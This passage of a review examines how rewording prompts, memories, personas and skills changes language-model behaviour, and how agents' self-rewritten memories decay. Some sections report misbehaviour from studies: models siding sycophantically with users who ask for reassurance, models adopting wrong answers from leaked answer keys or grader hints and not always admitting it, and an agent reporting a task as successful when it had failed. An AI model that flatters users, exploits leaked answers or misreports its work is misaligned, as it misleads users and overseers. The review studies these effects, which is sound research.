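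An average over all samples can also hide a loss in the samples where wording matters most. The researchers classified 10 of the 200 samples with irrelevant facts as relying on an exact phrase or name that the question shares with a memory. They classified another 32 as relying on a single word that appears in both with different meanings, like "deep" in the example above. A paraphrase could easily remove this shared wording, but a random set of 50 would include only about ten of these 42 samples.

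The check changed the wording of the users' questions but not of the stored facts. The results suggest that users can't reliably avoid these failures by rephrasing a question. The check didn't test what would happen if the assistant had saved the same fact in other words.

### Requests for reassurance and other social cues

Users also influence a model by how they present themselves. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) put short lines before a statement or story to see whether nine open models became more likely to side with the user. The lines asked for reassurance, expressed distress or mentioned that people disagreed. Because they differ in meaning, comparing them does not test rewording.

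An appendix contains a paraphrase check, in which three of the cues were each reworded in two ways. For example, "I really need reassurance that I am right about this" became "Can you reassure me that my interpretation is reasonable?" In one part of the check, the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that rested on an unsupported assumption. In the other, it judged forum posts by people who, according to the forum's users, had behaved badly.

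The table shows how much each cue changed the rate of siding with the user. The last column applies the retained-benefit formula to these effects.

| Material and cue | Original wording | Average of two paraphrases | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, request for reassurance | +22.4 points | +19.8 points | 88% |
| Statements, distress | −0.8 points | +1.4 points | Not meaningful |
| Statements, instruction to judge independently | −19.6 points | −18.2 points | 93% |
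| Forum posts, request for reassurance | +15.3 points | +14.2 points | 93% |
| Forum posts, distress | +5.2 points | +6.1 points | 117% |
| Forum posts, instruction to judge independently | −4.2 points | −2.9 points | 69% |

Huang and colleagues checked only whether each of six effects kept its direction when the cue was reworded, and five did. The effect of distress on the statements changed sign, but it was close to zero in both wordings, so the change is poor evidence that the cue is fragile.

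Checking only the direction of an effect is also a lenient test, because a cue could lose nine-tenths of its effect and still pass, so the effect sizes are more informative. The request for reassurance kept about nine-tenths of a large effect when reworded, on both kinds of material, which is the best result for any social cue here. But the appendix doesn't give the number of items or any intervals, and averaging the results for the two paraphrases could hide that one worked much less well than the other.

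It is also unclear whether the models responded to the request or just to words such as "right", "reasonable" and "correctly". Testing a negated line, such as "I don't need reassurance that I am right about this", would help show which.

### Hints that point to an answer

A wrong hint can change a model's answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. A hint counted as successful if the model switched to that option. Averaged over the six hints, the success rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

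The hints differed from each other even more than the models did. Each was used in 5,976 runs, so Young's counts of successful hints give these approximate rates:

| Source of the hint | Share of runs in which the model switched |
|---|---|
| An answer key that someone had accessed without permission | 54% |
| The answer that the automated grader expects | 47% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 34% |
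| An answer key in the question's metadata | 26% |
| The model's own supposed answer in an earlier conversation | 11% |
| No text, but the wrong option moved to first place | 3% |

The professor ranks above the grader in the paper's text, which doesn't match these counts. The low rate for moving an option serves as a rough noise floor and suggests that chance switches explain little of the stronger hints' effect.

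These results don't show whether a hint still works when reworded, because each type had only one wording. The types also differ in how forceful they are. The professor "believes" the answer is correct, while the hint about the stolen key presents the answer as established and includes an instruction to use it. Some of the 20-point gap between the two could come from phrasing rather than the source.

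One indirect sign that phrasing matters comes from comparing two studies that used the same six types of hint. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that had swayed it 39% of the time in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, and 74.8% of the time in Young's study, which worded the hints more explicitly. Young lists the wording as a possible reason for the difference, along with updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Both figures measure how often the model admits to using a hint, rather than whether the hint works.

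### Labels around supplied text

The label in front of a statement can affect a model's answer as much as the statement itself. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, put a false sentence of the form "The answer is (B)" before 500 difficult multiple-choice questions and changed only the label in front of it. GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly without the sentence. The table shows how often it gave the false answer with each label.

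| Label | GPT-5.5 gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| "Instruction:" | 95.6% |
| "Reference:" | 80.2% |
| No label | 72.4% |
| "Evidence:" | 71.6% |
| "Example:" | 11.4% |

This test was easily strong enough to support its main conclusion. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer with "Instruction:" but not with "Example:" on 421 questions, and the reverse never happened. The difference was 84.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±3 points. Three other models also adopted the false answer least often with "Example:", at rates 53 to 73 points lower than with "Instruction:".

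However, these labels are not paraphrases, because an instruction is meant to be followed and an example is not. A model that treats them differently may be responding to their meaning. A test with nested labels supports this interpretation. When Zhu and colleagues placed the "Instruction:" sentence inside an "Example:" label, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer only 5.8% of the time, even though the word "Instruction" was still there.

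"Reference:" and "Evidence:" are closer to being synonyms, and their rates differed by 8.6 points. Repeating the "Reference:" condition in a separate run changed its rate by only 2.4 points, so the difference between the two labels is probably real. Llama-3-8B followed the false sentence most often, 88.4% of the time, when the label was the invented word "Zorple:", so adoption can evidently be high even when the label has no meaning. The most consistent effect is that "Example:" lowers the rate of adoption.

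DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the false answer 73.6% of the time when the sentence giving it was labeled "Note:" and 44.6% of the time when it had no label, so presenting an agent's memory as a note could greatly increase its influence. But every sentence in the main test was false and gave the answer directly. In arithmetic problems, where the model had to work out the answer, adoption fell almost to zero. An agent also has to act on a lesson such as the one about tests, so the lesson's label may matter much less.

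### Several wordings of the same evidence

A supplied document may contradict what a model learned in training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, studied which versions of a document models accept in that case. They first measured how firmly a model held its own answer by asking each question in seven paraphrases and grouping the answers that agreed. If N(c) of the n answers fall into group c, the strength of the model's memory is:

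S = Σ [N(c)/n] × log[N(c)/n]

Seven matching answers give a strength of 0, the maximum. Six matching answers and one different one give −0.41, and seven answers that all differ give −1.95. The method treats answers that change with the question's wording as a sign of weak knowledge.

The researchers then gave each model evidence for a different answer and let it choose between the two or say it was uncertain. All six models kept their own answers more often when their memory was stronger. On one set of popular questions, GPT-4 kept its own answer almost half the time. Correcting a model's firmly held belief with a supplied memory is therefore harder than filling a gap in its knowledge. A rewording could fail at the first and succeed at the second, so a tester should report the two separately.

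Presenting several paraphrases of the same evidence made the models more receptive to it than repeating one sentence or adding detail to that sentence. The comparison with repetition rules out the explanation that the models only needed to be shown the claim more often. The result doesn't show that any one paraphrase works as well as another, since the models were given several together. The models tested, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, are now old.

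### Personas

A persona is a description of a character for the model to play. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas of adults with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Each model described a typical workday and filled in a questionnaire about itself. Three of the models then rated all the workday descriptions, including their own, without seeing the personas. The questionnaire scores and the ratings both range from 0 to 36.

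Each persona had three versions. The original described behaviour in ordinary sentences, the paraphrase reworded and reordered them, and the third gave ratings out of 7 with short explanations. Each average in the table comes from about 350 runs.

| Persona | Version | Questionnaire | Rating of the workday description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Moderate | Original | 21.1 | 17.6 |
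| Moderate | Paraphrase | 19.3 | 15.9 |
| Moderate | Ratings out of 7 | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| High | Original | 28.2 | 19.9 |
| High | Paraphrase | 28.6 | 19.4 |
| High | Ratings out of 7 | 30.1 | 20.7 |

After paraphrasing, the high persona had 103% of its original effect on the questionnaire and 97% on the ratings. The moderate persona had 72% and 89%. With so many runs, the moderate persona's drop is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single paraphrase. It also didn't recur in a second experiment with longer conversations. After six turns, models given the paraphrased moderate persona scored 19.5 on the questionnaire, and those given the original scored 18.6.

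The version with ratings did much worse, keeping only 6% of the moderate persona's effect on the questionnaire and scoring lower than no persona in the second experiment. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues describe the three versions as semantically equivalent, but this one is milder. The original mentions missed deadlines and unfinished projects, while the version with ratings describes someone who is "generally functional" and whose lapses cause only minor disruption. We would therefore expect lower scores from models that follow the meaning.

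The paper reports that the version of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variance in scores, but this figure can understate the effect of wording. The personas range from almost no symptoms to severe ones, so differences between them account for nearly all the variance. The statistical model also assumes that a version shifts every persona's scores by the same amount, but the ratings lowered the moderate persona's scores and raised the high persona's, and these opposite shifts largely cancel out.

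A second persona study, *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026), reworded the text around the persona. It simulated crowds in which a model decides how each person feels, given a personality and a description of what others are doing. One output is how pleasant the person feels, from −1 to 1. In a scene with alarmed bystanders, a neurotic person scored −0.60 and a stable one −0.20.

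Durupinar rewrote the general instructions in plain and in formal language and left the personality description unchanged. Neither version changed the score by more than 0.06 in any of four scenes, and the gap between neurotic and stable people remained. Deleting the personality description reduced the gap to less than 0.01, so the description was producing the gap. The test was well controlled, but it covered only two rewordings and one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The 40 runs per condition add little to the range of evidence, because repeated runs gave almost identical answers.

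Changing the model had a much larger effect than rewording the instructions. The average gap between the two personalities was 0.08 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.32 with Gemini. In a full simulation of panic spreading along a line of people, every Gemini run produced a wave of alarm and none of the 20 GPT-4o-mini runs did. The reworded instructions were tested only on single decisions, and small shifts could add up in a crowd, where each person reacts to the others.

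### Which cues have held up

Requests for reassurance and strongly drawn personas held up best under rewording, each keeping roughly 90% or more of its effect. Both had large effects in their original wording, and large effects are the easiest to measure, so this doesn't show that weaker cues are more fragile.

| Cue | What the researchers reworded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request for reassurance | The cue, twice | It kept 88% and 93% of its effect, on an unstated number of items. |
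| Instruction to judge independently | The cue, twice | It kept 93% of a large effect and 69% of a small one. |
| Expression of distress | The cue, twice | The effects were too small to judge. |
| High ADHD persona | The persona, once | It kept its whole effect over about 350 runs. |
| Moderate ADHD persona | The persona, once | It lost some of its effect in one experiment and none in the other. |
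| Personality in a simulated crowd | The surrounding instructions, twice | Its effect barely changed, in one model. |
| Personal facts | The user's question, once for each of 50 samples | There was no clear change, but a shift of 10 points could have gone unnoticed. |
| Hints that point to an answer | Nothing | Their robustness to rewording is unknown. |
| Wrapper labels | The label, mostly with a change of meaning | The label made a very large difference. |
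| Evidence in documents | The evidence, with several versions shown together | Several wordings worked better than one repeated wording. |

None of these studies took a stored memory that improved a model's answers, reworded it, and measured how much of the improvement remained.

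## What happens when models rewrite their own memories

Agents that write notes after a task often merge, shorten and edit them later, usually without anyone checking the new wording. In this process, which researchers call consolidation, a model rewrites stored experiences into shorter or more general notes to save space or cover more cases. If the notes become less useful, the cause may be the new wording or missing content.

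### One lesson through three rewrites

Suppose the agent rewrites the lesson about tests three times, each time starting from the previous version. The scores in this example are invented. With no lesson, the agent solves 40 of 100 tasks.

| Version | The lesson | What the rewrite removed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Before you submit a fix, write a short test that reproduces the bug and make sure it passes." | | 52 |
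| First rewrite | "Write a short test that reproduces the bug, and see it pass before you hand in a fix." | Nothing | 51 |
| Second rewrite | "Write a short test, and see it pass before you hand in your work." | The link to the bug, and the limit to fixes | 45 |
| Third rewrite | "Check your work before you hand it in." | The test | 41 |

The first rewrite is the only paraphrase, and it retains 92% of the benefit. The other two remove advice, and the third retains only 8%. A tester who compared only the first and last versions might wrongly conclude that the lesson depends heavily on its wording. The second rewrite also drops a condition, so an agent that follows it might waste time writing a test for a change to the documentation.

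A model can change a text's meaning even when asked only to paraphrase it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models paraphrased texts up to five times, each time starting from the previous output. With medical texts, the share of outputs that expressed greater certainty than the original grew as the paraphrasing continued. In the same way, a note that a timeout may mean the server is down could become a note that the server is down.

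Models also make errors when they first write a memory. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 391 memories that models had written from long conversations. Of these, 78 (about 20%) were unsupported by the conversations or contradicted them. A typical error combines two true facts into a false one. For example, someone moves to Boston and starts a new job, and the model records that they moved because of the job. The percentage is approximate because models did most of the judging and saw only selected passages of each conversation.

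### Context collapse

Content can also disappear all at once. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which a model rewrites its entire store of advice after every task. They used AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps the store contained 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, in what the researchers call context collapse, the model cut the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no stored advice.

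The benefit of the advice fell from 3.0 points to −6.6 points in one step. Because more than 99% of the text was gone, we can learn almost nothing from the drop about sensitivity to wording. This is also a single case, so the exact size may be partly due to chance.

Their remedy is to store advice as separate items and make small updates. Each item has an identifier and counters for how often it helped or harmed. One copy of the model attempts the tasks, a second extracts lessons, and a third turns those lessons into short new items. Ordinary software then adds the items to the store and removes near-duplicates. Adding a lesson about dates therefore leaves the lesson about tests unchanged.

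The researchers also ran their system without these incremental updates. The average of two success measures was 53.3% with no stored advice, 56.9% with stored advice but no incremental updates, and 70.3% with both. Stored advice therefore gave only 21% of the full benefit without the updates. The itemised updates preserve both the wording and the content of old advice, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

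Small updates don't always prevent a decline. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on AppWorld with newer models. After 400 steps, its score was 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5. Because the final score can't exceed the peak, chance alone would usually produce some decline, but it is unlikely to explain 50 points.

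### One update or many

The main experiments in *Useful Memories Become Faulty* used puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which a solver sees grids of coloured cells before and after a change and must work out the rule. The researchers generated their own puzzles, each combining a way to select objects, such as taking the largest, with a way to change them, such as recolouring. The model had to write a program that made the change.

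They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write notes from the correct solutions. In one condition it received all the solutions in a single update. In the other, called streaming, it updated its notes after each puzzle and went through the set ten times. They then tested it on the same 19 puzzles. With notes from single updates it still solved all or nearly all of them, but with streamed notes it solved only 10, or 52.6%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, while the body gives it as the accuracy, which fits the plotted result.)

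The model had the correct solutions throughout, so poor experience can't explain the drop. Some of the drop is probably due to luck, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved. When they repeated the comparison ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with notes from single updates and 55.8% with streamed notes, a gap of about 14 points instead of more than 40.

They also ran a larger test ten times, on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of streamed updates and 38.5% after ten passes. The no-memory figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers used those runs to choose the puzzles. That choice doesn't bias the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%. The reported standard deviations give the fall a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 21 points, so the later passes clearly reduced accuracy.

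After one pass, average accuracy had barely fallen, but the model now failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The notes seem to have made some puzzles easier and others almost impossible.

Four other models managed their own notes as coding agents and could freely inspect, revise and delete them. Each score comes from 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
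|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above its no-memory level, although the paper describes all four as ending at or below theirs. GPT-5.5 improved by only one puzzle, and measuring from each model's best score again exaggerates the decline. Even so, after 400 steps of note-taking, three of the four models did no better than they had without memory.

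### Which part of an update does the damage

The researchers next restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update, and after 400 updates they tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same kinds. Without memory it scored 38.6%. The last column divides each benefit by the benefit of the raw records, here the stored solution programs.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy | Share of the raw records' benefit |
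|---|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% | 12% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% | 30% |
| Add and delete notes | 64.0% | 67% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% | 83% |
| Write no notes and keep the raw records | 76.6% | 100% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that rewriting notes in place is the most damaging step, but the table supports this less clearly than they suggest. Forbidding rewriting while keeping the old notes visible raised the score by only 6.8 points, which equals the standard deviation of the 43.2% score across ten runs. Hiding the old notes as well added another 20 points. But when the model updated its notes every eight puzzles instead of after each one, hiding the old notes lowered scores slightly. Rewriting and the influence of old notes both seem to do harm, but the experiment doesn't establish which does more.

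Accuracy with the best restricted method was 6.6 points lower than with the raw records, and the paper attributes this gap to information that the model lost when it first summarised each solution. But the gap may instead come from replacing code with prose. When the researchers supplied raw records in ordinary language instead of code, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with the best restricted method.

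This comparison between code and prose is the closest the study comes to a rewording test. The prose kept 84% of the code's benefit. The test is imperfect because a description can leave out steps that a program has to specify.

Longer contexts were not the main problem, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with unsolved puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Failed searches are also an unlikely cause, because the researchers generally put every note into the context at test time.

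### Three ways that notes go wrong

Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose three causes for the decline. One is that the model merges lessons that don't belong together. After ten passes over 19 puzzles of six kinds, GPT-5.4's entire memory was one note about finding a frame and hollowing out the objects inside it. The model was then given a new puzzle whose rule was to erase everything of one colour. The program it wrote without the note worked on all ten test grids, but the one it wrote with the note looked for a frame and failed on all ten.

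Another cause is that rewriting removes the details and conditions that make a lesson usable. GPT-5-mini wrote a note based on a puzzle about recolouring the largest object and then rewrote it 50 times. The first version mentioned "max size" as an example of what to compute, but the last referred only to a "derived per-object numeric attribute", a phrase that covers many properties besides size.

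The third cause is overfitting, or learning the quirks of the examples instead of the general rule. When the model kept receiving one kind of puzzle, its notes still helped with exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

All three are mainly failures of content. The same model wrote the single-update notes and the streamed notes from the same solutions with the same prompt, so their style was probably similar, but one set was much more useful. In the frame example, the model understood the note and followed it, so the problem was that the advice was wrong for the puzzle, not that the wording was unfamiliar.

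A further experiment also suggests that misleading content in the notes contributed to the decline. When the researchers used an automatic method to improve the prompt around the streamed notes, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt instructed the model to treat the notes as tentative hints and to trust the examples when the two conflicted. Wording may also have contributed to the decline, but the researchers never compared two notes with the same content in different words.

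### Shortened and revised skills

Agents also use skills, which are folders of written instructions for a type of task. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, shortened 40 human-written skills and ran an agent three times on each task. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller of their two models. The retained benefits are calculated from the published counts.

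| Skill | Average tokens | Success | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7% | |
| Original | 4,550 | 42.5% | 100% |
| Some original sentences removed by a program | 3,566 | 44.2% | 111% |
| Rewritten by a model as plain text | 2,785 | 37.5% | 68% |
| Rewritten by a model under headings | 2,981 | 29.2% | 16% |

The program removed 22% of the tokens, while the two rewrites removed 39% and 34%. The result may therefore reflect how much text each method kept, rather than whether it kept the original words. Xu and Wu suggest that the rewrites lost details the agent needed.

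The two rewrites test form better, because a script produced both from the same list of short instructions. The version with headings also labelled each instruction with its kind, priority and operation. It scored 8.3 points lower than the plain text, with a 95% interval from 18.3 lower to 0.8 higher. This suggests that form can matter even when the instructions stay the same, at least for a small model. But no difference between versions of the skills was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the figures for retained benefit are rough estimates.

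In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied revisions that developers had made to real skills. They counted an answer as compliant if it contained the command or file path that a rule required. In 154 cases, the revision changed only explanations or examples and kept the rule word for word. These revisions raised compliance by 1.7 points across four models, while adding a new rule raised it by an average of 41 points across 16 models.

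A new rule helped mostly when it named a command or path that the old skill had not mentioned. If the old skill already contained that command or path, the new rule raised compliance by only 8 points. In 18 of 30 such cases sampled, the new rule restated an existing one, for example by moving it from a table to a list. Restating a rule therefore seems to change little, though compliance was already 61% in these cases, which left less room for improvement.

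In a control experiment, stating the rule raised compliance by 15 points more than only mentioning the command or path. Deletions also suggest that a rule's content matters. Removing a rule that duplicated another lowered compliance by 12 points, while removing one that developers had replaced lowered it by 58. These figures come from only 27 and 24 cases, respectively.

The string check misses answers that follow a rule with different wording. When people judged a sample of the answers, the estimated gain from a new rule was even larger, at about 52 points.

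### When rewriting helps

Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, found that consolidating notes greatly improved recall. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long, and edited its notes every night. After the tenth night, it correctly answered 76% of questions about the conversations, compared with 14% without the nightly edits.

Both memories had the same size limit, which by the tenth night was 117,000 tokens, less than a tenth of all the conversation so far. Without rewriting, the memory contained only the most recent messages that fit, so most of the facts needed to answer the questions were missing. In the puzzle experiments, the raw records fit in the context. Rewriting is more likely to help when the alternative is to discard the record.

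Recall also showed no downward trend, staying between 59% and 89% for questions from one to ten nights old. The model edited separate items instead of replacing the whole memory, and it stored facts about users, which may be easier to preserve than general rules for solving puzzles. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a model trained specifically to consolidate memories improved an existing set of notes by rewriting them, which is further evidence that decline is not inevitable.

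Zou also altered the conversations before each nightly rewrite. Random text from *Moby-Dick* in 40% of messages had no effect on average recall, because Claude Opus 5.5 recognised it and left it out of the notes. Plausible but wrong details in 40% of messages lowered recall from 76% to 60%. Even when at least one message with the right answer remained intact, the model answered only 40% of questions correctly, compared with 75% when nothing had been altered. A check of writing style would therefore miss notes that are fluent but poor.

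### When the memory is accurate but out of date

A memory can fail even if it stays exactly as the agent recorded it. In *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents used a calendar, a task list and an email service whose interfaces changed without notice. For example, an agent schedules a meeting by listing people under "attendees", and the calendar then renames that field to "guests". When the agent uses "attendees" again, the calendar accepts the request but stores a meeting without participants, and the agent reports success.

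After such changes, six models succeeded in an average of 46% of tasks when they had completed an earlier task themselves, and 88% when the researchers had written the record of the earlier task instead. The hand-written record also included an extra step, in which the agent read back the stored result to check it, so the difference does not by itself show that people write better memories. Agents copied that step in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after their own earlier task.

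Without the extra step, hand-written records led to 58% success, so that step accounts for 30 of the 42 percentage points. The other 12 could come from wording, but the agents' own records may also have contained different searches and reasoning.

Depending on the test, 60% to 73% of the agents' memory files also contained the outdated field or value. Rewording tests normally require names and commands to stay the same, which here would preserve the mistake. The tools must therefore stay unchanged between writing a memory and testing it, or the tester may mistake an outdated memory for a badly worded one.

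### Separating wording from content

A study of consolidation can separate the effect of rewording from the effect of lost content by adding two versions of the note. The tester first lists every instruction and condition in the original note and marks which ones survived, much as Liu and Zhao divide a memory into claims, relations and qualifications and check each one. The tester then writes one version that keeps the original wording but omits the lost content, and another that keeps the model's wording but restores that content.

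For the second rewrite of the lesson about tests, the four versions could be as follows. The scores are again invented.

| | All the content | Only the content that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | "Before you submit a fix, write a short test that reproduces the bug and make sure it passes." (52 tasks) | "Before you submit your work, write a short test and make sure it passes." (46 tasks) |
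| The model's words | "Write a short test that reproduces the bug, and see it pass before you hand in a fix." (51 tasks) | "Write a short test, and see it pass before you hand in your work." (45 tasks) |

Effect of lost content = ½[(52 − 46) + (51 − 45)] = 6 tasks

Effect of new words = ½[(52 − 51) + (46 − 45)] = 1 task

The second rewrite lost seven tasks in total, six of them because content was missing. The tester should also try the shorter versions padded to the same length with irrelevant text, and insert every version by hand to rule out search failures.

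The tester should save the notes after every update, because one update can erase nearly everything in them. The tester should also run the whole process several times from the same experiences. A model may drop a condition in one series of rewrites and keep it in another, so testing ten series once each is more informative than testing one series ten times.

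## Making memories and prompts less dependent on wording

### Deciding whether to do anything

A developer who sends one fixed prompt to one fixed model needs no remedy. For everyone else, the size of the problem depends on how often the wording will change as well as on how much a change costs. If p is the share of sessions in which the agent receives a reworded memory, B is the benefit of the original and R is the retained benefit, then

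Expected loss = p × (1 − R) × B

Suppose a lesson helps the agent solve 12 more tasks in every 100, a typical rewording preserves 60% of that gain, and a fifth of sessions contain a rewording. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.4 × 12, or about one task per 100, which may not justify much work. If every session contains a rewording, the loss is nearly five tasks per 100.

The simplest remedy is to prevent the rewording. A developer can exclude an important lesson from consolidation, or use itemised updates and keep the raw records. Neither approach helps when users phrase things in their own way. The developer should also check whether the damaging rewordings dropped a command or a condition and, if so, restore it.

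### Choosing a wording whose rewordings also work

Developers often write several candidate prompts and keep the one with the highest score. But if other people or models will reword the prompt, the scores of its rewordings matter more than its own score. Here are two invented candidates for the same lesson, with benefits in percentage points.

| Candidate | Own benefit | Benefits of five rewordings | Average of the rewordings | Worst rewording |
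|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 15, 12, 17, 4, 13 | 12.2 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 13, 12, 14, 11, 12 | 12.4 | 11 |

Candidate A performs better when its exact wording is kept, but B is safer to share with people who may reword it. Performance under the worst rewording is the right criterion when a single bad session would do serious harm, while average performance across rewordings is enough when somebody can catch the failures.

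Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, built a search that rewards both accuracy and stability. A model writes paraphrases of the current prompt, and the software measures the flip rate, which is how often an answer changes between the prompt and its paraphrases. A model then proposes new prompts based on the examples that flipped or came out wrong. The software accepts the best one if it improves this score:

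J = ½ × accuracy − ½ × flip rate

They compared this with a search for accuracy alone, using three models on three tasks that involve reading medical records. The flip rate fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and the average over all nine went from 21% to 13%. Accuracy fell in seven, and its average went from 72% to 68%.

The largest drop in flip rate is also the most doubtful result. On a yes-or-no task, Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate fell from 31% to 4%, but its accuracy fell from 63% to 53%. A prompt that led the model to give nearly the same answer to every question would produce similar numbers. The final scores also appear to come from the same 50 examples used in the search.

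Choosing a better wording can also only help so much. If A and B mean the same thing, every rewording of A is also a rewording of B, so neither can be more robust to rewording in general. A can be more robust than B only to rewordings that stay close to A, and vice versa. Larger gains have to come from changes in content, such as a more precise definition. Kolbeinsson and colleagues' search could add such content, since it wrote new prompts in response to specific errors.

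### Avoiding a lucky choice

Random error tends to make the best of several scores too high, just as it tends to make the worst too low. If K candidates are equally good and each score has an independent error with standard deviation e, the best score exceeds the true score by about 1.03e when K is 4 and 1.77e when K is 16. If e is 4 points, the excess is about 4 points for four candidates and 7 for sixteen.

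Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the problem in models that rewrote their own instructions over many rounds and kept any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better instructions over whole runs.

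Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points, which is more than many memories add. Because this error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 1,000 questions.

Smaller projects have also found that results from a few development examples may not hold on new ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied on 24 development examples but differed by 8 points on 120 new ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which concerns AI-written clinical notes, prompt searches produced gains of 5 to 7 points on 20 consultations, but these gains did not appear on 47 held-out consultations. The paper recommends measuring the old prompt on the held-out set before the search begins, testing only the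 winning prompt on that set, and keeping the old prompt unless the winner beats it.

A search for a robust wording can overfit to the rewordings it uses, as well as to the tasks. A candidate may do well with five paraphrases because one model wrote them all in the same style. The tester therefore needs to hold out some rewordings, preferably by a different writer, as well as some tasks, and test the winner on the held-out rewordings and tasks together.

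### Storing a fact under several wordings

Another option is to anticipate the rewordings and store them all. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) does this with personal facts, which it writes into a model's parameters instead of its context. At each point in a text, a fixed calculation turns the last two or three tokens into the addresses of about 16 rows in the model's large memory table, and the model adds their contents to its hidden state. To store the name of a user's doctor, Li adjusts the rows for the end of "My doctor's name is Dr." until the model continues with the right name. The method depends on wording by design, because those rows have no effect unless a text contains the same short run of tokens.

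Li tested four facts with five phrasings each. With one phrasing of each fact stored, the model answered 10 of the 20 correctly, but four of those were the stored phrasings themselves, so it succeeded on only 6 of 16 rewordings. "My physician's name is Dr." worked because it ends like the stored phrasing, while "I love the spice" failed as a rewording of "My favorite spice is". With all five phrasings stored, the model answered all 20 correctly, but computation rose from about one second per fact to five. The test used only stored phrasings, so this result doesn't show that the model would answer a sixth phrasing correctly.

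The same limitation affects a comparison with text memories. On 16 facts with four rewordings each, storing every rewording in the memory table gave 96.9% accuracy, while systems that searched stored text reached 60 to 75%, but the text systems apparently stored each fact only once. When the question used the original wording, text search was nearly perfect and the memory table scored 68% with 100 facts stored.

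For a memory stored as text, the idea works best for keyword search, which depends on shared words much as Li's table does. A developer could save several phrasings of the lesson about tests as search terms for one record and insert only one of them into the context. This uses some extra storage but no extra context. The software has to treat the phrasings as one record, or they could fill all three places in the search results.

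Giving a fact in several wordings helps less when a language model reads it in context than the jump from 50% to 100% suggests, because the model can often use text in its context even when the wording is unfamiliar. The extra wordings also take up context, although Li, Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that several paraphrases of a piece of evidence persuaded older models more than repetition did. If the fact changes, every copy has to be updated, and a missed one can leave the old version in use.

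### Asking in several wordings

A developer who can't predict the wording can run the model with several wordings and take the most common answer. Suppose each wording gives the right answer 70% of the time and the errors are independent. A majority of five is then right 84% of the time. But if each wording is right only 40% of the time and the wrong answers agree, the majority is right just 32% of the time. In practice, different wordings share some of their errors, which makes both the gain and the loss smaller.

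This requires no training but multiplies the compute needed for every answer. It suits questions with short answers. For the coding agent, whose patches will rarely match exactly, it is better to generate a patch with each wording of the lesson and keep one that passes the project's tests.

### Training the model on several wordings

Training is the most expensive remedy and is open only to people who can change the model's parameters. Sadrieh compared several ways of doing it on 48 datasets, then tested the models on 11 datasets with tasks and prompts they had not seen. The methods build on one another:

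1. Ordinary instruction tuning puts each example in one wording. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.
2. Mixed training uses the same loss but shows the model each example in about five wordings, shuffled among all the others.
3. Consistency training adds a penalty when two wordings of an example lead to different probabilities for the answer:

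Loss = cross-entropy + λ × average JS(pᵢ, pⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the model's output probabilities with wordings i and j, JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence used earlier to compare such probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

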